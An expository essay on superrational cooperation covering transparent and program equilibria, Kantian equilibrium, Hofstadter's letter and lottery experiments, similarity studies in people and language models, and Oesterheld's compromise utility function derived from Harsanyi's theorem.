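In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting. This eliminates the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates, because that player gets 0. Cooperating now guarantees 2, which eliminates mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation. Fourny proved that any surviving outcome is unique and Pareto optimal. If another outcome were better for one player and no worse for the rest, it would have survived every round of elimination too.

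In the donation game with twenty players, the elimination takes six rounds:

| Round | Each player's guarantee | Cooperators in the remaining outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | None, or 4 to 20 |
| 2 | $6 | 4 to 20 |
| 3 | $13 | 8 to 20 |
| 4 | $21 | 12 to 20 |
| 5 | $29 | 16 to 20 |
| 6 | $37 | 20 |

Only universal cooperation is left. (The game has ties, since a player doesn't care which of the others cooperate. Fourny suggests breaking ties with small changes to the payoffs, and changes of a few cents wouldn't affect the result.) With nineteen players, however, universal cooperation pays only $36. The guarantee of $37 in the sixth round then eliminates every outcome, so the game has no perfectly transparent equilibrium, even though Hofstadter's argument for cooperating is just as good for nineteen people as for twenty.

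Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other, also has no perfectly transparent equilibrium. The drivers get 0 each if both go straight and 2 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, which rules out the crash. Once the crash is ruled out, going straight guarantees 3, but no outcome gives both drivers 3, so no outcome remains. Hofstadter's method still gives an answer, which is that both should swerve. Fourny showed that when a symmetric game does have a perfectly transparent equilibrium, it always matches Hofstadter's answer. In a sample of about 205 million random two-player games with three actions per player, about two-thirds had a perfectly transparent equilibrium.

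For players with different goals, the method has the advantage of using only each player's ranking of the outcomes, so nobody has to compare one player's utility with another's. But it can leave a player worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, as in this game from Fourny's paper, where the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |
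| Middle | 4, 5 | 6, 8 | 7, 9 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 8, 3 | 9, 7 |

Bottom is the row player's best action whatever the column player does, and the only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, with payoffs of 9 and 7. The elimination instead ends at Middle and Right, with payoffs of 7 and 9. The row player gets 2 less than at the equilibrium and would have good reason to reject this as a compromise.

### Programs that read each other

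Fourny's players predict one another by applying the same logic to the same assumptions. In a program game, each player instead submits a computer program, which reads the other programs' code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player can gain by submitting a different program. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, traces the idea to Howard and to Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced this equilibrium in 2004.

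CliqueBot, a simple program, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but a single extra space in one of them would make both defect. FairBot, which is more flexible, cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on a proof about the first. Barász, Christiano and four colleagues nevertheless proved that they cooperate. They used Löb's theorem, which concerns statements about provability. For any statement S, if the axioms prove that "if S is provable, then S is true", they also prove S. Levine outlines the argument:

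1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S had a proof, each FairBot would eventually find it and cooperate. So if S is provable, S is true.
3. The axioms of arithmetic are strong enough to prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, they also prove S. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as FairBot's axioms prove only true statements about the programs. So no program can exploit it in a prisoner's dilemma, and two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

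This FairBot may have to search forever. Andrew Critch designed a version that considers only proofs up to a set length, and two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. Finding an explicit limit that works is still an open problem. Other programs simulate their opponent instead of searching for a proof. They skip the simulation with a small probability so that two of them don't simulate each other forever.

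Reading another player's program is different from resembling that player. Ann's choice of program can causally affect what Bob's program does, because his program reads hers. Even a causal decision theorist therefore has a reason to submit FairBot. In the donation game, one person's reply can't affect another's, so a player who cooperates because of similarity has to treat their own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. Programs that can read each other also don't need to be similar, since FairBot cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate, however different its code is. And submitting a program is a commitment, whereas a person who correctly reads a friend's intention to cooperate can still defect.

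Program equilibria are no more selective than dependency equilibria. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that ignores the others and always takes that player's equilibrium action. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium. Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as Fourny reports it, allows every outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. In the donation game, those are the same 1,047,226 outcomes.

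### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer takes a different approach, named after Kant's principle of acting as one would wish others to act. Each player asks which strategy they would like everyone to follow. In a symmetric game, this leads to Hofstadter's answer. In *Kant-Q* (2026), software agents that don't know the payoffs of such a game learn this answer by trial and error. They update their estimates only after rounds in which they all chose the same action.

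If the players' positions differ, it may not make sense for them all to do the same thing. Roemer therefore considers changing everyone's contribution in the same proportion. Contributions form a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer that everyone multiply their contribution by some common factor. If each contribution helps all the other players, or each harms them all, any such equilibrium in which everyone contributes is Pareto optimal.

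But the equilibrium depends on how the players measure their contributions. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) gives the example of two countries reducing pollution. Reductions are cheaper for country 1, and each country's payoff is the total reduction minus its own spending.

| | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.50 | 1.80 |
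| Both scale their pollution cuts | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Both scale their spending | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Both countries do better in either Kantian equilibrium than in the Nash equilibrium, but country 2 gains only 0.03 under one measure and 0.23 under the other. Roemer accepts this dependence on the measure and regards the choice of measure as part of the model's moral content. The dependence can go unnoticed in a symmetric game, because changing the measure in the same way for everyone leaves the condition for a symmetric equilibrium unchanged.

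The players could also scale only the part of each contribution above some agreed minimum. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, proved that in a broad class of games, suitable minimums can turn any Pareto optimal outcome in which everyone contributes into a Kantian equilibrium. So players who all agree to do likewise could reach any of these outcomes, depending on the minimums they start from.

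## What people and language models do when told they think alike

An equilibrium can show that cooperation is consistent with rational choice, but not that anyone reasons their way to it. Cooperation is weak evidence of superrationality, because people also cooperate out of kindness, loyalty or concern for their reputation. Experimenters therefore have to find out whether players cooperate because they expect others to reason as they do.

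### Hofstadter's letter to his friends

In 1983, Hofstadter ran an informal test with prize money from *Scientific American*. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, with that choice counting in a two-person prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. He told them that they were all about equally bright, that they should try to earn as much money as possible rather than beat the others, and that they must not consult anyone. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

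Several defectors gave a version of the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to pressing one of two buttons, knowing only that one pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating, but decided that he couldn't affect what anyone else did. Robert Axelrod, whose research showed how well cooperative strategies do in repeated dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

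The cooperators' reasons were no closer to superrationality. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled than swindle someone else. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter complained that people were cooperating "for the wrong reasons".

Scott Buresh came closest to the argument that Hofstadter wanted. He assumed that everyone was going through the same mental process. Since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he expected about a third of the group to cooperate, which was nearly right. But he then treated that forecast as fixed, without counting his own final choice as evidence of what the others would choose. He calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected.

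The experiment had no comparison group, and Hofstadter later wished the letter had stressed that everyone would be reasoning to the same answer. The result suggests that clever people seldom find the superrational argument unprompted, but it gives little evidence of how many would accept it once they heard it. The logician Bob Wolf heard it and still favoured defecting.

Wolf also invented a game in which distrust is the only reason to defect. Twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Wolf said he would push even if the others were all logicians. Holding back pays more on average only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%. If they decide independently, each of them must be at least 89% likely to hold back, so a fairly small doubt about each person is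 enough to justify pushing.

### The Luring Lottery

In his June 1983 column, Hofstadter invited anyone to enter a lottery by postcard. Entrants could claim as many entries as they liked by writing a number on the card, and a larger number gave a proportionally better chance of winning. The prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries claimed.

He estimated that about 10,000 people read the column carefully enough to think the problem through. If they had all sent one entry, the prize would have been $100 and each reader's expected winnings would have been one cent. If they had all stayed out, nobody would have won anything. Superrational readers would do better if each rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 sides and sent a single entry only if one particular side came up. This would produce one or two entries on average, with about a 22% chance of none. The expected prize would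 be nearly $520,000, or about $52 per reader. The die needs enough sides to keep the number of entries low, but not so many that there would too often be no entries.

More than 2,000 people replied. Of these, 1,133 claimed one entry, 33 claimed a million, and 14 claimed a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Others filled their postcards with definitions of numbers so large that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the largest, and the prize was effectively zero.

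Many of the people who claimed a single entry congratulated themselves on cooperating, but their entries alone would have cut the prize to about $880. Hofstadter thought the real cooperators were those who had rolled the die and, in nearly every case, sent nothing. A few wrote to tell him they had done this. Nobody can know how many others there were, because a superrational reader who lost the roll looks the same as a reader who wasn't interested. The motives of the people who sent enormous numbers are also unclear, since some were probably competing to name the largest number rather than to win money.

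### Similarity in controlled experiments

The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed that people compare how likely another player is to make the same choice with a threshold set by the game. Let m be the probability of a match. In a prisoner's dilemma, let R be each player's payoff if both cooperate and P if both defect, while a lone defector gets T and a lone cooperator gets S. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of mR + (1 − m)S, and defecting has an expected payoff of mP + (1 − m)T. Cooperating is better if

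m > (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

Choosing an action based on how likely the other player is to choose the same one is evidential reasoning, with the added assumption that a match is equally likely whichever action the player chooses. For the payoffs in Hofstadter's letter, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two of his friends picked at random would have matched only about 56% of the time.

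Fischer tested the rule on 215 students by varying both the threshold and how similar the other player seemed. The table shows how many cooperated.

| Threshold | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 33% | 59% |
| 80% | 25% | 34% |

Similarity increased cooperation, and increased it more when the threshold was lower, which fits the rule. In a later study, *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023), pairs of strangers met briefly before playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, 46.8% of those who saw little similarity cooperated, compared with 64.5% of those who saw a lot. In chicken, the figures were 51.1% and 77.5%. But this study measured perceived similarity rather than assigning it. People who liked their partner may have both felt more similar and wanted to be kind.

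Chierchia and Coricelli (2015), in *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination*, separated similarity from liking. Their 68 participants rated 100 adjectives twice, once for how well each word described them and once for how much they liked the trait. Participants then saw a partner's self-ratings on three of the words, which the researchers had made up. A partner could therefore share a trait the participant disliked, or have one the participant liked but lacked.

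In each game, participants chose between a safe sum and a chance of $15. In one game, a stag hunt, they got the $15 only if both players tried for it. In the other, an entry game, a player got it only if the other did not try. Similarity made people more willing to try for the $15 in the stag hunt and less willing in the entry game. Being paired with someone they liked but did not resemble had no such effect. The participants seem to have expected similar people to choose as they did, which is part of superrational reasoning. However, in a stag hunt, a player who expects the other to try for the $15 has an ordinary reason to try too. In a prisoner's dilemma, no prediction gives a player an ordinary reason to cooperate, because defecting always pays more.

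People expect others to play as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, which the psychologist Joachim Krueger calls social projection. According to *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma: an experimental comparison between pure and mixed strategies*, Acevedo and Krueger attribute this tendency to evidential reasoning and to differences in how much people care about others' payoffs. But expectations may also affect how people play, since people may cooperate because they expect cooperation and want to return it. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* explains cooperation in anonymous one-shot games this way.

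An experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 helps separate the two explanations. Participants cooperated in 3% of their choices when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. People who want to return kindness should cooperate most when they know the other player has cooperated. Superrational players should cooperate only when they don't know the other player's choice, because once they know it, their own choice is no longer evidence about it, as in the example of the postal worker.

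The drop from 37% to 16% is therefore the best sign in these studies that some people reason roughly superrationally. Shafir and Tversky did not think the participants had a good argument, though. They called the pattern quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player's without really believing it can. Rachel Croson found that asking people to guess the other player's choice also reduced cooperation, by about 30%. Guessing may have led them to treat the other player's choice as settled, as Buresh did.

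### Language models given a similarity score

Researchers can replay a one-shot game with a language model and change only one number in the instructions. Recent models defect when they are told nothing about similarity. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, and all six defected throughout.

Kundu and colleagues then told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, using scores from 0% to 100%. They explained in the prompt that the score measured how alike the two players reasoned about the same strategic problem, that each player was trying to maximise its own points, and that both had the same information. The main game was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Spohn's, and each model played it ten times at each score.

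| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

If the score is the probability that the other player would make the same switch, cooperating becomes worthwhile above 50%. The six models in the first row began to cooperate every time at scores between 60% and 80%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made little difference to their choices, as it should. When Kundu and colleagues instead increased the benefit of cooperation enough to lower the threshold to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost every time at scores between 10% and 30%.

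In their written reasoning, the models usually justified cooperation as the way to get the most points for themselves, as the prompt had asked, which suggests that kindness was not their main motive. Another language model checked this reasoning for seventeen kinds of justification. Appeals to superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses, while appeals to the players' combined welfare were mostly absent. Written reasoning does not always reflect what produced a model's answer, but here it is consistent with how the models responded to payoffs.

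Some of the reasoning repeated the philosophers' dispute. In one response, at a score of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that cooperating would earn an expected 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and chose to cooperate. In another, at 100%, it argued that two identical reasoners would both notice that defection is dominant and therefore defect. GPT 5.4 mini gave the same argument, which is essentially Binmore's reply about rational twins.

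Other results are harder to explain as superrational inference. Kundu and colleagues told the models that some similarity scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how anyone reasons. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Three models also cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Wording also mattered. When the prompt described the same scores as differences, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%. People can also respond to uninformative similarities, and tend to be more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

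A similarity score based on real behaviour can also mislead. Kundu and colleagues compared five of the models on questions about morality, personality and decision theory, and found similarities of 62% to 99%. One of the five, GPT 5.4 mini, never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its score, so a model that cooperates with it because of their similarity score gets nothing.

The models may also have learned the superrational argument from published discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Their response to new payoffs shows that they can apply the argument, but not that they would have found it themselves. Training doesn't lead every model to the same conclusion, however, since GPT 5.4 mini consistently gave the causal answer. Kundu and colleagues also cite tests by the AI company Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, whereas most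 human specialists lean against it.

### Models told that they face themselves

Telling a model that it is playing against itself has less consistent effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 in a game of twenty rounds. In each round, a player received 10 points and could put any of them into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. In the first two studies, the opponent was really a different model.

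In the first study, when both players were told to maximise their own payoffs, the models contributed between 2.0 and 3.3 points more per round if they believed they were playing against themselves. When both were told to put collective welfare first, they contributed between 0.4 and 2.8 points less. Superrationality could explain the increase but not the decrease, because players who want the highest total should contribute whoever they face. Loyalty to one's own kind doesn't explain the decrease either. In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who they faced and no longer asked for reasons. The effect on selfish players shrank to between −0.6 and +0.5 points.

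The models in the first study seldom mentioned playing against themselves, though they sometimes noted that both players had similar reasoning abilities. A repeated game also gives players an ordinary reason to cooperate, since contributing now may encourage the other player to contribute later. A 2026 experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln suggests why a name alone may not be enough to produce cooperation. According to Kundu and colleagues, cooperation depended on whether the models expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether it was the same model.

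Some models can work out the similarity for themselves. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that models that planned ahead came to cooperate consistently in simple social dilemmas. They attribute this to each model's uncertainty about its own future decisions, which it learns about by deliberating. If a model has inferred that its partner behaves similarly, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too. In some of these experiments, the models judged similarity from records of how each had played against the same third parties, so they had no past cooperation from each other to reciprocate.

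## What a compromise utility function is

In these experiments, every player had the same options and payoffs. Oesterheld proposes that players who own or want different things use the same standard to judge outcomes, even if their actions differ. That standard is the compromise utility function, or u*.

### The cake case

To illustrate the problem, Oesterheld describes three players who reason very much alike and own some cake. Each player's utility is proportional to how much cake they eat, but their tastes differ.

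| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Cakes owned | Utility if everyone keeps their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 |

The players know everything in the table but can't communicate. Each can send one box to each of the others, with any amount of cake in it, and receives the others' boxes only afterwards. Keeping everything is the dominant strategy, because sending cake leaves the sender with less and has no effect on what arrives. If they all do this, their utilities are (3, 3, 1).

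All three players would gain from a division Oesterheld suggests, in which player 1 gets one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 gets the other strawberry cake, and player 3 gets the remaining two vanilla cakes. The utilities are then (5, 4, 2). If player 1 then swaps the strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, player 1 gains 1 and player 3 loses nothing, so the utilities become (6, 4, 2).

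In the donation game, a player could reach the best common outcome by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Here it is unclear what "the same" means. Suppose player 1 sends the strawberry cake to player 2. Player 2 has no strawberry cake to send, so the others can only follow some more general rule that player 1's action fits. There are several:

- Send away half of your cakes. Player 2 would send one and a half vanilla cakes and player 3 would send half a strawberry cake, but the rule doesn't say to whom.
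- Send away the flavour you like less. Player 2 would give up everything, while player 3, who likes both equally, would get no guidance.
- Send each cake to whoever has the highest value for it in the table. Player 1 would get all the vanilla and player 2 all the strawberry, for utilities of (8, 8, 0), and player 3 would be worse off than before.

A player who sends some strawberry therefore can't tell how much vanilla to expect in return. Even players who know they use identical decision procedures may not know how likely each combination of actions is, given their own action. Oesterheld sees the problem as partly this uncertainty and partly that it is unclear who deserves how much. He adds that symmetry is a matter of degree. If one player in a donation game gained slightly more from cooperation than the rest, it could still be obvious what everyone should do.

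Some uniform rules would leave everyone better off than keeping their own cakes. For example, if the three players shared every cake equally, their utilities would be about (3.3, 4, 2). But (6, 4, 2) gives player 1 almost twice as much without making the others worse off. Treating all cakes and players alike fails to make full use of the differences in taste that make trading worthwhile.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), lists many other ways in which potential cooperators may differ. (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality, Oesterheld's name for this kind of cooperation between distant civilisations.) Some goals are more common than others, easier to promote, or better known to outsiders, and people differ in their expertise and resources. The post argues that these differences need not end cooperation, as long as the players choose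 a general procedure in similar ways. People in different positions can then follow the same procedure and do different things.

A player can also be wrong about which procedure they are following, which CLR calls "superrationalizing". Suppose people with a popular goal decide to support whatever benefits the largest number of goals. They may think the rule is impartial when they chose it because it suits them. It doesn't suit people with rarer goals, so they have no reason to choose it. The mistake is similar to that of Dennis, who wanted everyone to cooperate except people named Dennis, but it is harder to notice.

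### Maximising one shared function

Let uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) be player i's utility when the n players take the actions a₁ to aₙ. An evidential decision theorist would ideally choose the action that gives the highest expected uᵢ, conditional on choosing it. Since players in asymmetric positions can't work out these conditional expectations, Oesterheld replaces them with a criterion that is easier to apply. The function u* also assigns a number to every combination of actions, but it is the same function for all the players. They each follow the same rule:

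1. Find the joint plan, with one action for each player, that has the highest expected u*.
2. Carry out your own part of that plan.

The rule changes what the players have to be similar about. Player 1 now has to ask what adopting u* indicates about whether the others will adopt it, instead of what sending a strawberry cake indicates about whether player 2 will send a vanilla one. The new question is easier to answer because u* covers all three positions, so a player's reasons for adopting it needn't depend on their position.

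Each player still wants only to eat as much cake as possible, and follows u* because doing so is evidence that the others will too.

With an imperfect correlation, following the rule may be worthwhile for some players and not for others. Suppose that, to reach (6, 4, 2), player 1 sends the strawberry cake to player 2, who sends two vanilla cakes to player 1 and one to player 3. Player 1 gives up 1 and can receive 4, while player 2 gives up 3 and can receive 4. As in the donation game, whether the plan is worthwhile for either of them depends on how much more likely the other is to follow it if that player does. This difference in probability has to exceed 1/4 for player 1 and 3/4 for player 2. Player 3 gives up nothing.

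The players must also choose the same plan, and they may not if several plans have the same u* or if the players have different information. Oesterheld thinks that civilisations with different information about the universe and about one another's goals are especially unlikely to choose the same plan.

CLR adds that all players can expect to gain from the compromise only if each looks for the action that u* ranks highest, rather than settling for any action that u* counts as an improvement. The easiest improvements often benefit the most popular goals, so if everyone stopped there, people whose goals are hard to promote could expect to lose by joining. Looking for the highest-ranked action includes looking for rare opportunities to do a lot for an unusual goal.

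### Why u* is a weighted sum

So far u* could be any function. Oesterheld places one condition on it, stated in terms of lotteries, which are probability distributions over joint plans. If every player likes lottery P at least as much as lottery Q, then u* must rank P at least as high as Q. In the cake case, u* therefore can't rank (5, 4, 2) above (6, 4, 2).

Oesterheld describes the condition as a decision to consider only a certain class of functions, which makes it more likely that similar players will limit themselves in the same way. A player loses very little by accepting it, since it rules out only functions under which the player would give something up to move from P to Q when nobody wants to.

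Even so, the condition determines the form of u*. There must be weights λ₁ to λₙ, none of them negative, and a constant b such that

u* = b + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

This is a version of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 as part of an argument for utilitarianism. Oesterheld and Treutlein both credit the version with non-negative weights to Michael Resnik and Peter Fishburn. Harsanyi's result was right, but his proof was faulty. According to *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985), he implicitly made assumptions the theorem doesn't need.

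The theorem also assumes that the players and u* all rank lotteries by expected utility. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, lists the four axioms behind this assumption:

- **Completeness:** any two lotteries can be compared.
- **Transitivity:** if P is at least as good as Q and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- **Continuity:** if Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
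- **Independence:** mixing both P and Q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

A person violates continuity if they would refuse even the smallest risk to one goal, however much of another they could gain. Oesterheld leaves such preferences aside, but suggests that under uncertainty they usually amount to pursuing only the more important goal.

It may seem surprising that such modest premises lead to addition, when the players could have multiplied their utilities or looked only at the worst-off player. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both of them like coconuts least. Compare two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss:

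| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second lottery | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob gets a strawberry |

In both lotteries, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Each of them is therefore indifferent between the two lotteries, so u* must value them equally. Set u* to zero for the outcome in which both get coconuts. The first lottery is then worth half of u*(both get fruit they like), while the second is worth half of u*(only Ann does) plus half of u*(only Bob does). It follows that

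u*(both) = u*(only Ann) + u*(only Bob).

The general proof has three steps:

1. If two lotteries give every player the same expected utility, the condition applies in both directions, so u* values them equally. Expected u* therefore depends only on the list of the players' expected utilities.
2. Choosing between two lotteries at random averages the players' expected utilities, and it averages expected u* in the same proportions. The only functions that preserve averages in this way are constants plus weighted sums.
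3. If one player's utility can rise while the others' stay the same, that player's weight is the amount by which u* changes for each unit of the increase. The condition doesn't allow u* to fall when one player gains and nobody loses, so the weight can't be negative.

The third step needs more work if the players' utilities can't vary separately, for example because two players want exactly the same thing. Hänni handles this case geometrically. With a finite number of outcomes, a utility function is a list of numbers, one per outcome, so it can be treated as a point in space. The points that equal a constant plus a non-negatively weighted sum of the players' utility functions form a cone. If u* lay outside the cone, a flat surface would separate u* from it. The direction perpendicular to that surface would give a way to shift probability between outcomes that lowered expected u* without lowering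 any player's expected utility. This would violate the condition, so u* must lie in the cone.

The second step works because mixing lotteries makes every average of two achievable lists achievable too, which means the set of achievable lists is convex. De Meyer and Mongin (1995) proved in *A note on affine aggregation* that convexity is enough for the theorem even when the alternatives aren't lotteries.

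### What the condition leaves open

The signs of the weights depend on the condition the players impose on u*. A weaker condition would only require u* to assign P and Q equal utility whenever every player is indifferent between them. u* would still be a weighted sum, but the weights could be negative. As Hänni points out, even the negative of the sum of everyone's utilities would qualify. Oesterheld's condition guarantees that non-negative weights are possible. Guaranteeing positive weights for everyone requires a stronger condition. Under it, u* must rank P strictly above Q whenever someone strictly prefers P and nobody prefers Q.

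The difference matters because Oesterheld's condition allows weights of zero. Player 1 could choose the weights (1, 0, 0) and keep both cakes. These weights satisfy the condition because a function that measures only player 1's utility never ranks P below Q when everyone likes P at least as much as Q. The condition therefore determines the form of the compromise utility function but doesn't require any player to give weight to the others' utilities.

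The weights are also not always unique. If two players have the same utility function, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the weighted sum. One player's weight could even become negative this way without changing any decision.

If the condition holds only approximately, u* is still close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets u* rank P below Q by up to some small amount ε even though everyone likes P at least as much as Q, and proves that u* is then always within ε/2 of some non-negatively weighted sum plus a constant. For example, suppose u* is a weighted sum plus a bonus of 0.1 for sending the cake in blue boxes, although no player cares about the colour of the boxes. Two plans that everyone likes equally can then differ by 0.1 in u*, so ε is 0.1. The weighted sum plus a constant of 0.05 differs from u* by 0.05, or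 ε/2, whatever the colour of the boxes.

Some philosophers reject the premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can accept the condition for certain outcomes and deny it for lotteries. In the fruit example, Ann and Bob always do equally well in the first lottery, while one of them always does better in the second, so someone who values equality may prefer the first and so reject the condition. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to social preferences. If two players with equal weights want the same indivisible cake equally, u* assigns the same value to giving it to one of them outright as to tossing a coin for it, but many people would say the toss is fairer.

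These objections carry less weight against a compromise between people who each want only the best for themselves. If u* ranked Ann and Bob's first lottery strictly higher, it would still do so if the chance of heads were slightly reduced. It would then rank a lottery that both of them like less above one they like more, for the sake of an equality that neither asked for. u* doesn't require a coin toss for the indivisible cake, but it is indifferent to one, so the players lose nothing by having it.

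### Decomposing into local utilities

Carrying out one part of a joint plan is simplest if its value doesn't depend on whether others carry out theirs. A utility function decomposes into local utilities if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action only:

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + uᵢ₂(a₂) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ).

Here uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) is what player j's action contributes to player i's utility. Treutlein calls the same property additive separability.

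uᵢ decomposes into a sum of local terms exactly when the effect of changing any one player's action, with the others held fixed, is the same whatever the others are doing. If uᵢ decomposes, the other players' terms cancel out of the change. Conversely, suppose the players switch from a fixed combination of actions to new ones, one at a time. If the effect of each switch depends only on who switches and to what, then uᵢ is its starting value plus the sum of these effects, which is a sum of local terms.

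The donation game passes the test. A player always gains $5 by choosing D and $2 from each other player who chooses C. Spohn's prisoner's dilemma also passes, since each player gets 1 for defecting plus 2 if the other cooperates. Hofstadter's dilemma fails, since defecting gains $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector. This does little harm because the total payoff is still highest when both cooperate, and each player's part in that is obvious.

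In the cake case, the players' utilities decompose because a slice is worth the same to its recipient no matter how many others arrive. If the players grew tired of cake, the value of a slice would depend on what the others had sent. Treutlein points out that, for the same reason, utilities don't decompose for people who care about average happiness across the universe, or for whom some good has diminishing returns across the universe as a whole. They do for people who care about total happiness. He and Oesterheld both consider decomposability a more natural assumption for civilisations that can't affect one another than for people on Earth, who constantly interfere with each other. But even distant civilisations may have goals that don't decompose, such as wanting a theorem proved somewhere but having no use for a second proof.

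If every player's utility function decomposes, so does u*. To prove this, Oesterheld writes u* as a weighted sum and groups the terms by who acts instead of by who benefits:

u* = b + Σᵢ λᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = Σⱼ [ b/n + Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) ].

The expression in square brackets depends only on player j's action, so it is player j's local part of u*. (The last formula in Oesterheld's proof omits the sum over i inside the brackets, though the line before includes it.) The constant b doesn't affect anyone's choice. Player j therefore only needs to work out how much each available action would benefit each player, multiply these benefits by the weights, and add them up.

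The compromise is much more robust when u* decomposes, because each player's best action by the standard of u* then stays the same whether or not the others do their parts. A joint plan whose parts depend on each other can fail badly if somebody makes a mistake. In the cake case, player 1 can decide where to send the strawberry cake by comparing three weighted values, without knowing how many cakes the others own.

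### Why all players need the same weights

Each player can maximise a weighted sum separately, but Oesterheld argues that they lose some of the possible gains if they use slightly different weights, each giving some priority to their own goals. Suppose two players can each take 10 for themselves or give 12 to the other. If each gives their own utility a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of 0.8, both keep the 10, since 12 × 0.8 is only 9.6. With equal weights, both would give, and each would receive 12.

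Oesterheld concluded that everyone should maximise the same sum. He was moderately confident that biased weights always leave some gains unclaimed, but had no proof. Treutlein later proved a result of this kind for utilities that decompose. It has two parts:

1. If all the players maximise the same weighted sum, and every weight in it is positive, the outcome is Pareto optimal.
2. If at least two players use weights in different proportions, and each player's range of options has a smooth boundary, the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

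The first part holds because u* is a sum with one part for each player, so when each player maximises their own part, they maximise the whole sum together. If some other outcome were better for one player and no worse for the rest, its weighted sum would be higher, which is impossible because the sum is already at its maximum.

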